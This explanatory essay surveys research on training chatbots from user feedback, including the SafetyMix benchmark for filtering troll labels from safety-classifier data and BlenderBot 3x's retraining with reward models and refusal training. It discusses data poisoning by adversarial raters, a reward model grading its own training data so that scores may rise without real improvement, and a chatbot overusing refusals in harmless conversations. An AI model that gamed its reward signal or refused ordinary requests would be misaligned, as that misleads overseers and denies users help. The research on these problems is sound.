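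Later work suggests that a strong model can learn much from its mistakes alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained two language models on mathematics by penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones. The models improved, often as much as they did with standard methods that also reward right answers. Penalising a wrong answer shifted probability to other answers that the model was already fairly likely to give. This works if the right answer is among them, but it would not help a chatbot that had never encountered the relevant fact.

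Comparing two replies to the same message gives a model more guidance than labelling one reply, because it shows the model a better reply. By the end of 2023 this had become the more common approach. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapted the Cringe loss to such pairs. An automatic judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 54.7% of the time. The figure was 47.7% when the researchers used the same pairs but labelled one reply good and the other bad. BlenderBot 3's users saw only one reply at a time, so their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not provide such pairs.

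### Turning complaints into corrections

A complaint often contains enough information to work out a better reply. Shi and colleagues trained a model to do this on the FITS data. They kept the thumbs and corrections for only a fifth of the replies, to imitate a public site, but kept all the written complaints. Their model took the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint, and generated 60 possible replacements. The satisfaction classifier chose the best one, or none if it rated them all as bad. The researchers left out complaints that gave little guidance, such as "You are talking nonsense!"

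Training BlenderBot 2 on these replacements, together with the replies that people or the classifier rated good, raised its share of good replies from 33.2% to 41.9%. Training it only on the corrections people wrote gave 39.4%. Adding Director brought the share to 45.5%, close to the 47.0% that the FITS study achieved with all the labels, though the method relied on a complaint after every bad reply.

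Newer language models can revise their own replies without a specially trained corrector. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort users' messages from more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried again and gave feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The researchers had a model rewrite its earlier reply using the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the new version to the old one. A complaint can therefore produce a pair of replies to compare, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone does not.

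They also tested the method on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong but did not correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Researchers have also found ways to trace a complaint to particular words. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a different kind of answer and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The paper's method compares the probability of each word in the original reply with its probability when the complaint is added to the model's input. Words that become less likely probably helped cause the complaint, so training discourages those words in particular. The Cringe loss, by contrast, penalises every word of a bad reply.

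Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found an advantage similar to that of step corrections in the FITS study. A model trained with step-by-step criticism of its reasoning scored 16.11 points higher than one trained only on whether its answers were right, and 5.27 points higher than one trained on complete model solutions. The criticism came from another language model, though, not from users.

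A follow-up message from a mistaken or malicious user can also make a reply worse, so Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that their reward model scored lower than the original.

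## How the researchers tried to separate trolls from helpful users

Ju and colleagues tested six ways to train a safety classifier when some users lie about which messages are safe. When ordinary trolls made up half the users, the best method cut the classifier's error rate from 31% to 12%. It removed users whose labels looked wrong too often, then removed suspicious messages from the remaining users. None of the methods helped against trolls who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

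### Learning from labels that may be lies

The researchers modeled the problem as one in which each user submits messages and labels them safe or unsafe. A helpful user might label "I hope your exam goes well" safe and an insult unsafe, while a troll might swap the two labels. A classifier trained on all the messages would learn partly from the troll's false labels, but discarding all of them would also lose the helpful user's work.

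Most earlier research on faulty labels dealt with random mistakes, or with mistakes that depend on the item being labeled, with little regard for who made them. On a public site, the wrong labels come from particular people, some of whom mislabel on purpose. Deliberate errors can do more damage than random ones because they may all push the classifier in the same direction. But someone who has lied about one message has probably lied about others, which can help identify the false labels.

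Example-level filtering decides whether to trust a label from the message and label alone. User-level filtering also considers what else the same user did. Suppose a user marks "I can see why nobody invited you" as safe. The label might be honest, since the message could be a joke between friends. But if the same user has also marked five obvious insults as safe, the label deserves less trust.

### The SafetyMix benchmark

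To compare methods, Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix, a benchmark that combines real messages with invented trolls. The messages come from the same project as the Build-It Break-It Fix-It data, in which crowdworkers tried to get offensive messages past a classifier. Half of the 30,000 messages are ordinary and half are difficult, and about 10% of the total are unsafe. A difficult unsafe message might contain no swearing and be offensive only because of its meaning.

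The researchers assigned the messages to imaginary users, about ten to each, and altered the labels to suit each type of user. Each experiment had 200 training messages, or about 20 users. The researchers used another 24 messages, which also contained false labels, to decide when to stop training and to set each method's thresholds. One setting had only helpers. In the others, half the users were trolls, all of the same type.

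| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Correct |
| Standard troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Difficult, safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% chosen at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
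| Gaslight troll | Difficult, unsafe only | Always "safe" |

With standard trolls, about 40% of labels are wrong, because half the users reverse 80% of theirs. Lazy trolls produce half as many wrong labels, since they choose at random and a random label is right half the time. They resemble bored or careless visitors more than malicious ones.

The researchers then tested each classifier on 1,000 ordinary messages with correct labels, of which 900 were safe and 100 unsafe. They used a balanced error rate, which gives the two kinds of message equal weight:

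error = ½ × (share of safe messages misjudged + share of unsafe messages misjudged).

A classifier that labeled every message safe would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced error would be 50%, the same as guessing at random.

Recognising unsafe messages is fairly easy with enough data, so the researchers kept the training sets small to make the task harder. In a separate experiment, they varied the share of labels that trolls had reversed and trained a classifier without any defence. Its error rose steadily and reached about 50% when half the labels were wrong and therefore contained no information about which messages were safe.

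### Finding labels that look wrong

The example-level methods look for labels that conflict with a classifier's own predictions. They use cross-validation, in which a model makes predictions only about data it did not train on. This matters because a classifier can memorise a false label it has already seen. Ju and colleagues used three groups of messages in the code they released:

1. They split the training messages into three parts and trained three classifiers, each on a different pair of parts.
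2. Each classifier predicted the labels of the part it had not seen.
3. If a prediction differed from the user's label, they either reversed the label or removed the message.
4. They trained a new classifier on the corrected messages and used it to correct the 24 messages they had set aside. They then trained the final classifier on the corrected data.

The three classifiers are trained on data from both trolls and helpers, so their predictions are unreliable too. The method depends on true labels outweighing false ones, which they do by about 60% to 40% with standard trolls. The method can also mistake an unusual message for a mislabelled one and discard an honest user's most informative example.

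Reversing a false label recovers an example that would be lost if the message were removed. But reversing a correct label by mistake adds a false one to the data, whereas removing a message by mistake only loses one example.

Soft bootstrapping, an older method that the researchers also tried, keeps every message. It trains the classifier towards a mixture of the user's label and the classifier's current prediction:

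target = *β* × label + (1 − *β*) × prediction.

A label of 0 means safe and 1 means unsafe. Suppose a user marks a message as safe, the classifier gives it a 0.7 probability of being unsafe, and *β* is 0.8. The target is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The classifier still learns that the message is probably safe, but with less certainty than it would from the user's label alone.

### Judging the user as well

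The simplest user-level method also begins with cross-validation. It removes all of a user's messages if the share of their labels that differ from the predictions is above a threshold. If the threshold is 30% and four of a user's ten labels differ, the method removes all ten messages, including the six whose labels matched the predictions.

Removing whole users discards the accurate labels that trolls sometimes give, and it keeps false labels from users just below the threshold. User-plus-example removal addresses the second problem. The researchers again remove the most suspicious users, then look at the remaining users and remove any of their messages whose label differs from the prediction. They can set a higher threshold for removing whole users because the later step can catch individual false labels.

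Soft per-user robust removal, or PURR, combines the two kinds of evidence in one score. It starts with a trust value for each label. If *p* is the predicted probability that a message is unsafe, a label of "unsafe" has trust *p* and a label of "safe" has trust 1 − *p*. As Ju and colleagues print the formula, the score is

score = *α* × trust in this label + (1 − *α*) × average trust in the author's other labels.

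The method removes messages whose score falls below a cut-off. Suppose someone marks a message as safe, and the predicted probability that it is unsafe is 0.4. The label then has a trust of 0.6. The table shows the result with equal weights (*α* = 0.5) and a cut-off of 0.5.

| Average trust in the author's other labels | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.75 | Keep |
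| 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.425 | Remove |

The same message with the same label therefore stays in the training data if the first user wrote it, but is removed if the second user did. A method that judges each example separately would have to treat both messages the same way.

The paper is inconsistent about *α*. In the formula, setting *α* = 1 excludes the author's other messages, but in the discussion of real conversations the researchers write that *α* = 0 does this. The idea is clear either way, but readers cannot tell which values of *α* in the paper's graph gave more weight to the user.

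### Error rates on SafetyMix

The researchers compared the methods with ordinary training, which uses every label as it stands, and with perfect removal, which was possible because they knew which labels were false.

| Method | Helpers only | Standard | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
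| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 28% | 16% | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| PURR | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |

Removing suspicious messages lowered the error rate against standard trolls from 31% to 19%, and user-plus-example removal lowered it to 12%. Even perfect removal left it at 8%, because the classifier had fewer messages to learn from. User-plus-example removal therefore achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement. It was also clearly the best method against master, safe and unsafe trolls.

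Ju and colleagues concluded that user-level methods work best, and the advantage of these methods came from combining evidence about the user with evidence about the message. With user-level evidence alone, removing whole users never did better than removing individual messages, and did worse in five of the seven settings. Most of the trolls gave some correct labels, which whole-user removal threw away.

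Against standard trolls, user-plus-example removal also caught more of the mislabeled messages, 83% compared with 68% for example-level removal. Only 54% and 57% of the messages the two methods removed were actually mislabeled. PURR caught 95%, but 48% of the messages it removed should have been kept, which may explain its higher final error rate of 15%.

PURR caught at least 95% of the target messages from standard and lazy trolls, but only 27% from unsafe trolls and 6% from safe trolls. The researchers remarked that it generally identified fewer trolls and removed fewer messages than the other methods, but that fits only the results for safe and unsafe trolls.

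Filtering can do some harm when there are no trolls. With only helpers, user-plus-example removal raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it discarded honest labels, while PURR and soft bootstrapping left it at 4%. This harm matters because most users of a real site may be helpers. Even on BlenderBot 3's site, only about a quarter of conversations counted as adversarial.

Small differences in the table mean little because the test has only 100 unsafe messages, so misclassifying one changes the error rate by half a percentage point. The researchers averaged most results over ten runs, but used five for soft bootstrapping and PURR because those methods have more settings to try.

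### Why gaslight trolls escaped

Without any defence, gaslight trolls raised the error rate to 21%. Soft bootstrapping left it there, and every other method made it worse.

Gaslight trolls submit difficult unsafe messages and mark all of them as safe. Helpers in SafetyMix submit only ordinary messages, so no user supplies a difficult unsafe message with the correct label. During cross-validation, the classifiers learn from some of the gaslight trolls' messages, then predict labels for the rest. Because the classifiers have learned to label subtle insults as safe, their predictions match the false labels and the filter detects no problem.

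The filter does find conflicts elsewhere, but most of the messages it removes are the wrong ones. Example-level removal caught only 12% of the messages it was meant to catch, and 71% of those it removed should have stayed. It discarded correct labels from helpers and left most of the lies in place, and the error rate rose to 31%.

Whole-user removal caught 63% of the target messages and removed no others by mistake, yet the error rate was 38%, the worst in the table. Perfect removal brought the error down to 5%, so removing most of the lies and nothing else should have helped. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

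Gaslight trolls may also do more damage than these figures show. The final test contained only ordinary messages, so it did not measure how well the classifier recognised the subtle insults that the trolls had taught it to accept.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a similar example from outside a benchmark. In a logged conversation, a user praised a language model for its replies to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. If developers treated the praise as a sign of quality, the model would learn to give more such replies.

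A developer could add a small number of difficult messages with trustworthy labels, so that the classifier has some evidence against the trolls' labels. The SafetyMix experiments did not test this, but a laboratory that employs crowdworkers could obtain such labels.

### A test on real conversations

The researchers also tested the filters on the 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations that crowdworkers had judged good or bad. The filters had to find the bad ones.

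This time the researchers used the output of an existing safety classifier, trained on crowdworkers' data and Wikipedia comments, as the trust value for each message, instead of training a classifier on users' labels. They compared an example-level method, which used only that value, with PURR, which also used the average trust value of the same person's other messages.

PURR did better for several values of *α*, removing fewer good messages by mistake for a given share of bad ones caught. The researchers published the comparison as a graph and did not give a number for the improvement. They did not test user-plus-example removal, the most successful method on SafetyMix, or train a new model on the filtered conversations to see whether it improved.

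This test also differed from SafetyMix in that it looked for people who wrote bad messages rather than people who gave false ratings. Xu and colleagues later found that the ratings in adversarial conversations were much more reliable than the messages, so a filter that finds rude people well could discard many honest ratings.

The crowdworkers marked messages as bad for being off topic or making no sense, as well as for rudeness. A safety classifier has little chance of recognising a polite but irrelevant message as bad, even with information about the sender.

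The existing classifier gave the filters an important advantage because trolls on the site had no influence on it. In SafetyMix, the filters had to learn what was safe from the same people they were meant to check.

### From a benchmark to a public site

Meta AI planned to use user-level methods to filter the data for later versions of its chatbot. These methods would be harder to apply to ratings on a real site than to the SafetyMix benchmark, partly because most users give so few ratings. Each simulated user in SafetyMix had about ten labels, while the few conversations on BlenderBot 3's site that contained ratings averaged two or three each. If someone has given only two ratings and one looks wrong, it could easily be an honest mistake.

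The trolls in SafetyMix also do not adapt to the filter. A real troll could first earn a high average trust by giving honest ratings. In the PURR example, if an author's average trust is 0.9, the filter keeps a label with a trust as low as 0.1, even though the classifier is 90% sure that label is false. A troll removed by a filter could also return as an apparently new user.

The trolls in SafetyMix also don't work together. If many people agreed to label the same insult safe, classifiers trained on their messages would learn to do the same, much as they did with the gaslight trolls.

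Ju and colleagues acknowledged other gaps. They used only English data, and the real conversations came from the United States. They expected trolls to behave differently in other places, citing the contrast between Microsoft's chatbots Tay and Xiaoice. Their methods also require a label for every message, but real users leave most messages unrated. Researchers could treat unrated messages as good or ignore them, but Ju and colleagues did not test which is better.

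The experiments covered a single round of training. The researchers did not know what would happen on a site where each version helps filter the data for the next. A few missed lies could make the next filter worse, or new honest data could correct the errors.

They also mentioned a defence that relies on people instead of a classifier. Wikipedia's editors find and reverse vandalism, and a chatbot site could similarly ask volunteers to judge suspicious feedback. BlenderBot's users did not interact with one another, so Meta would have had to build a way for them to review one another's feedback.

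### When trolls outnumber helpers

All these methods work only if there is some reason to trust the helpers over the trolls. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, explained why it is impossible in general to tell which group to trust when half the data is false, because the false data may look exactly like the true data except that it supports a different answer. If half of SafetyMix's users had reversed every label, for example, a correct classifier and one that got every label wrong would have fitted the data equally well.

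Charikar and colleagues proposed two ways around this. An algorithm can produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Or researchers can use a small set of carefully checked data to choose between the answers. They may need very few checked examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, showed how sharp the boundary can be. They developed a method for training simulated robots from people's comparisons of two attempts at a task. It learns a score for each attempt and a trust value for each rater, both at once. The probability that a rater prefers attempt A to attempt B is

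P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−trust × (score of A − score of B))).

Suppose A scores 2 points higher than B. A rater with a trust value of 1 has an 88% chance of preferring A. At a trust value of 0, the chance is 50%, so the rater's choices have no effect on the scores. At −1, it is 12%. The method then learns from the opposite of what the rater says, so a troll who always lies is as useful as a helper, provided the method correctly distinguishes the two.

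The researchers simulated groups of ten raters with every possible mix of reliable, random and lying raters. When reliable raters outnumbered liars, the method learned the right scores about 99% of the time. With equal numbers of each, it did little better than chance. When liars were the majority, it gave them high trust values and reversed the reliable raters' choices. Even with a reliable majority, it often failed if the initial scores were random and far apart, because the first trust values then depended on those scores.

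The method gave raters who lied only some of the time a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so it mostly ignored them. Many real trolls probably behave this way. Unlike many older methods, it does not need several people to judge the same item, so it suits a chatbot site where users rate their own conversations. But the raters in these experiments were simulated, and in the tests of trust each one supplied hundreds of comparisons.

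### Estimating how reliable each rater is

By 2026, methods that estimate each rater's reliability had become common in language model research. But according to *PEBS* (2026), the usual way to train a reward model was still to pool everyone's preferences and drop the information about who gave them.

The later method most similar to PURR is by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*. It also combines the plausibility of a rating with the record of the person who gave it. If *p* is the probability that a rating is right according to the model and *r* is the rater's estimated reliability, the method gives the rating a weight of

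*w* = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

With the numbers from the PURR example, a rating with *p* = 0.6 has a weight of 0.93 if the rater's reliability is 0.9, and 0.33 if it is 0.25. The method uses these weights in training instead of applying a cut-off. A weight below 0.5 pushes the model more towards the opposite of the rating than towards the rating. Each rater's reliability is the average weight of their ratings, which the method updates as the model improves.

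Cao and colleagues tested this on preferences from 227 real people, using an automatic judge to compare the trained models' answers with a reference model's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a win rate of 44.4%, up from 39.3% with ordinary training. But the method also improved models when the data did not identify the raters and the researchers treated them all as one person. Some of the benefit therefore comes from treating implausible ratings as suspect, which does not require knowing who gave them.

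The method has much the same weakness as cross-validation in SafetyMix. If the model starts out badly wrong, it may give false ratings high weights and learn from them. Cao and colleagues did not see this happen, but they began with models that already gave fairly good answers.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) compared people who had judged the same pairs of answers. Their method estimates the right answer and each person's reliability together, giving more weight to people who tend to agree with the estimated answers. On a test of difficult requests, it raised a model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 42.5%.

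The raters with the lowest estimated reliability were mostly people who had judged too few pairs for the method to estimate how reliable they were. This would be a serious problem on a site like BlenderBot 3's, where most raters rated only a few messages and hardly anyone rated the same message as someone else.

A single reliability score can also hide a troll. If 90% of messages are safe, someone who marks everything as safe will be right 90% of the time. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, instead estimated a separate set of error rates for each possible answer. Applied to safety labels, this method would give the troll an error rate of 0% on safe messages and 100% on unsafe ones. On real ratings of text summaries, it found different patterns of error among experts and crowdworkers without data on who belonged to which group. It assumes that raters are usually right, which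 is reasonable for people who have passed a screening test but less so for anonymous visitors.

Trolls also have a reason to adapt when the statistical methods for detecting them improve. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. It found that a test of users' voting patterns could catch careless attackers, but not those who imitated ordinary voters whenever their chosen model was not one of the two.

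### Honest people who look like trolls

A filter that removes people whose ratings look wrong may also remove people who sincerely disagree with the majority. For example, someone might be offended by a joke about a group they belong to, while most users consider it harmless. The methods in SafetyMix would count that person's honest label as an error, and several such labels would make the person look like a troll. The benchmark cannot measure this problem because it treats the crowdworkers' original labels as correct.

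Honest users can also share the same bias. *WildReward* (2026), a study of feedback in ordinary conversations with language models, found that users often reacted negatively when a model rightly refused a sensitive request. Someone annoyed by a refusal may still give good feedback on everything else. Filtering by user could discard that good feedback along with the bad, or accept the mistaken complaint because the user's other feedback is good.

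In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing raters with highly inconsistent judgements changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had only made random errors, removing them should have changed the averages much less.

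Ghafouri and colleagues argued that some people answer without having a real opinion, and that developers should check for this by repeating or rewording the question. Such checks can identify someone who answers at random, but a troll who lies consistently would pass them, as would an honest person who consistently understands the question differently from everyone else.

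## What retraining on the public's conversations achieved

BlenderBot 3x gave better replies than BlenderBot 3, according to both crowdworkers and visitors to the public site. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. The researchers relied mainly on paid judgements of the public's conversations, and users' own ratings added little to these. There is much less evidence that the full-size model was safer with hostile users.

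### Training the reward model

Users had rated only about 4% of BlenderBot 3's messages, leaving more than 2.6 million unrated. To label the rest, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users and on crowdworkers' labels for 22,928 messages. Usually three crowdworkers judged each of those messages.

The researchers held back 8% of each set for tuning and another 8% for testing. They tested the reward model only on messages that all three crowdworkers agreed on, which left out the most debatable ones. They also measured how well it distinguished safe messages from unsafe ones in the ordinary part of the Build-It Break-It Fix-It data.

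| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, filtered for trolls | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' ratings and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

The paid labels worked much better, although there were four times as many ratings from users. In a separate check, paid labels for 1,931 messages gave an accuracy of 82.5%, about the same as all the filtered user ratings together. By that measure, one message judged by three crowdworkers was as useful as about forty thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users.

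Users' ratings helped when paid labels were scarce. Adding them to 1,931 paid labels raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.8%, and adding them to 5,793 raised it by a full percentage point. With 7,724 or more paid labels, the ratings never changed accuracy by more than half a point.

This comparison favours the crowdworkers, because their judgements also set the standard in the test. If a user disliked a reply for a reason that the crowdworkers missed, the user's rating counted as wrong. Users' complaints had also helped the researchers find bad replies for the crowdworkers to judge, since about 9,600 of the paid labels were for messages that users had rated.

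The researchers chose the reward model in the last row for most of the later experiments. It was slightly worse at telling good replies from bad ones but far better at recognising unsafe messages. The deployment data contained too few unsafe messages for a model to learn much about them. A larger version with 3 billion parameters was slower and only 0.3 points more accurate.

### How little the troll filter added

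The filter discarded all of a suspicious user's ratings. When Ju and colleagues tested it on SafetyMix, it had cut the error rate against standard trolls from 31% to 23%. On the real ratings, it raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, correcting about one error in fifteen. Adding the filtered ratings to the paid labels then raised accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on safety by 2.8.

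BlenderBot 3's site may have collected few false ratings to remove. Half the users in SafetyMix were trolls, but much of the feedback on the site seems to have been genuine. If users and crowdworkers honestly disagreed about what makes a good reply, removing trolls would not reduce that disagreement.

The filter also had very little information about each person. If the classifier disagrees with one correct rating in five, an honest user who gives two ratings has a 36% chance of at least one disagreement. A strict threshold would remove many such users, while a lenient one would keep trolls who rated only a message or two.

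Retraining might have achieved more with a better filter. Xu and colleagues used the whole-user method, although a two-step method that removed suspicious users and then suspicious messages had reduced the error on SafetyMix to 12%.

In later work on ChatGPT conversations, Jin and colleagues found filtering essential. But they mainly filtered out poor training examples, which can be worth removing even if nobody is lying.

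### Experiments with a smaller chatbot

Training the full-size chatbot is expensive, so Xu and colleagues first compared methods on the 3-billion-parameter version. They used two automatic scores. One was the share of replies that the reward model classified as good. The other measured the overlap in words, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a reply and one that a lab member had provided for the same conversation.

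| Training data added | Called good by the reward model | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot 3) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Other public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All of the users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All of the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Bot messages that users rated | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Bot messages, labelled by a reward model trained only on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
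| Bot messages that the main reward model called good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Bot messages that it called good or bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training the chatbot to imitate its users made it worse on both measures. Training it to imitate all of its own messages changed little, because this reinforced its bad replies along with its good ones.

Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the reward model's score slightly but lowered word overlap to 15.22, well below its starting value. A reward model could also label the messages users hadn't rated and correct for some of the mistakes in their ratings.

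A reward model trained only on users' ratings raised the share of good replies to 89.5%, close to the main reward model's 90.4%. Measured by word overlap, however, its improvement was only about a quarter of the main model's. Users' ratings could therefore improve the chatbot without paid labels, but how much depends on which measure is more trustworthy.

The researchers trained on the bad replies with the Cringe loss. Leaving them out barely changed the reward model's score but reduced word overlap from 17.48 to 16.64. For the second round, the reward model labelled the retrained chatbot's own replies, as Adolphs and colleagues had proposed. The reward model's score for this round is 90.4% in the paper's text but 94.5% in its results table, and the lower figure appears to be a misprint.

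### A reward model that graded its own work

In the most successful experiments, the same reward model labelled the training data and scored the result. If it wrongly labelled vague replies as good, for instance, the chatbot would learn to be vague and then score higher for it. The improvement may be real, but a higher score could reflect either better conversation or replies that merely suit the reward model.

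Word overlap is a useful check because it does not depend on the reward model. Xu and colleagues found that overlap generally rose with the share of replies the reward model rated as good, but the second round raised that share by 4.1 points and overlap by only 0.28. Overlap is also a crude measure, since a good reply can use entirely different words.

While working on the full-size chatbot, the researchers noticed that the reward model failed to flag some low-quality replies, including ones with repeated phrases or missing punctuation, so they added simple rules to catch them. Without such rules, a chatbot trained for several rounds could have learned to make more of these mistakes while its reward score rose.

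An automatic judge can also fail to recognise a real improvement. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models revise faulty answers with and without feedback. They had planted some of the faults, for example by changing a database command to delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A small model fixed 77.9% of the planted faults with simulated feedback and 42.7% without it.

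They then took the cases in which the small model had fixed the fault only with feedback, and asked a larger model which revision was better. The larger model chose the correct one 87.7% of the time when it could also fix the fault without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback. A model is therefore a less reliable judge of the mistakes it cannot find by itself, which are the ones where users' feedback is most valuable.

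The same pattern appeared with feedback from real conversations. The feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, an automatic judge preferred it in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small one's. These figures are less certain because human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed.

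The difficulty is partly that a judge may not know what the user wanted. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* used a reward model to compare answers that took account of a user's complaint with answers written from scratch. The model rated the answers that took account of the complaint higher in 19% of cases when it was not given the complaint and in 48% when it was.

### The retrained safety classifier

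Xu and colleagues also used the crowdworkers' labels to retrain the safety classifier. They measured the result with the F1 score, which is calculated from precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a classifier flags 80 messages and 60 of them are unsafe, its precision is 75%. If there were 100 unsafe messages in all, its recall, the share of them it caught, is 60%, and its F1 score is about 67 out of 100.

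| Test messages | Launch classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment data | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Build-It Break-It Fix-It, ordinary | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Build-It Break-It Fix-It, difficult | 86.2 | 78.7 |

The rise from 51.4 to 98.4 overstates how much better the new classifier was. The researchers acknowledged that the launch classifier had already screened the bot's replies, so the unsafe ones left in the data were those it had missed. If the bot drafted 100 unsafe replies and the classifier stopped 90, only the other ten would reach users and enter the data. The classifier's recall on those ten would be zero, even though it had caught 90% of the unsafe drafts.

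The launch classifier still scored 51.4, probably because the labelled data also included users' messages, which stayed in the record even when the classifier flagged them.

The new classifier learned to recognise many of the failures that had reached the public. Training on crowdworkers' attempts at abuse had not been enough to teach the old classifier to do this. The result supports the researchers' case for collecting data from real users, but it does not mean that the new classifier would stop 98% of hostile visitors' future attempts.

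Xu and colleagues wrote that retraining did not affect performance on the standard datasets, but the score on the difficult Build-It Break-It Fix-It messages fell by 7.5 points. This drop could matter on a site where some visitors try to get past the filter.

### Teaching the chatbot when to refuse

The researchers wanted the chatbot to write safe replies itself, so that the filter would have less to catch. Training on the reward model's labels did not achieve this. In the most hostile conversations, it lowered the 3-billion-parameter chatbot's share of safe replies from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers suggested that the reward model took too many qualities besides safety into account and approved some unsafe replies.

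Meta's researchers tried several ways to add safety training. To test them, they sorted conversations into four levels of difficulty, based on how many messages the launch classifier had flagged and whether the reward model had approved of the bot's original reply. The easiest level had no flagged messages, and the hardest had at least 5% flagged. The retrained classifier then judged the new replies.

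| 3-billion-parameter chatbot | Called good by the reward model | Word overlap | Safe, easiest level | Safe, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Trained on the reward model's labels | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Also penalised for unsafe replies | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| Also trained on one refusal | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
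| Also trained on varied refusals | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Also trained on varied refusals and when not to use them | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |

Penalising unsafe replies with the Cringe loss hardly improved safety and often made the chatbot incoherent. This method only teaches a model what not to say, and the training data probably contained too few examples of good replies about sensitive subjects.

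The researchers then returned to baked-in safety, which Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2020. They first trained the chatbot with a single refusal, such as "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" The classifier rated almost all its replies safe, but the reward model rated only 39.7% of them good. Because the refusal appeared so often in training and wasn't tied to what the user had said, the chatbot also used it in harmless conversations.

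The researchers tied each refusal to the conversation by extracting a name or subject from the latest message and putting it into one of several templates. If a user made a hateful remark about immigrants, the refusal would mention immigrants. This reduced the overuse but did not end it.

Adding counterexamples finally taught the chatbot both when to refuse and when to answer normally. The researchers paired safe conversations with refusals, marked the refusals as bad replies, and trained the chatbot on them using the Cringe loss. For example, if someone asked for a pasta recipe, a refusal to discuss pasta was marked as a bad reply.

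With this method, 99.6% of replies at the hardest level were safe, and the reward model's score was the same as before the safety training. Word overlap fell only from 17.48 to 17.18. Also penalising unsafe replies raised the share of safe replies to 99.8% but lowered the reward model's score slightly, to 88.8%.

As with the reward model, the classifier that graded the replies had also picked out the unsafe examples for training. The test also counts every refusal as safe. A hostile conversation can include reasonable questions, and the scores do not show how many of those the chatbot refused to answer.

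### The full-size model

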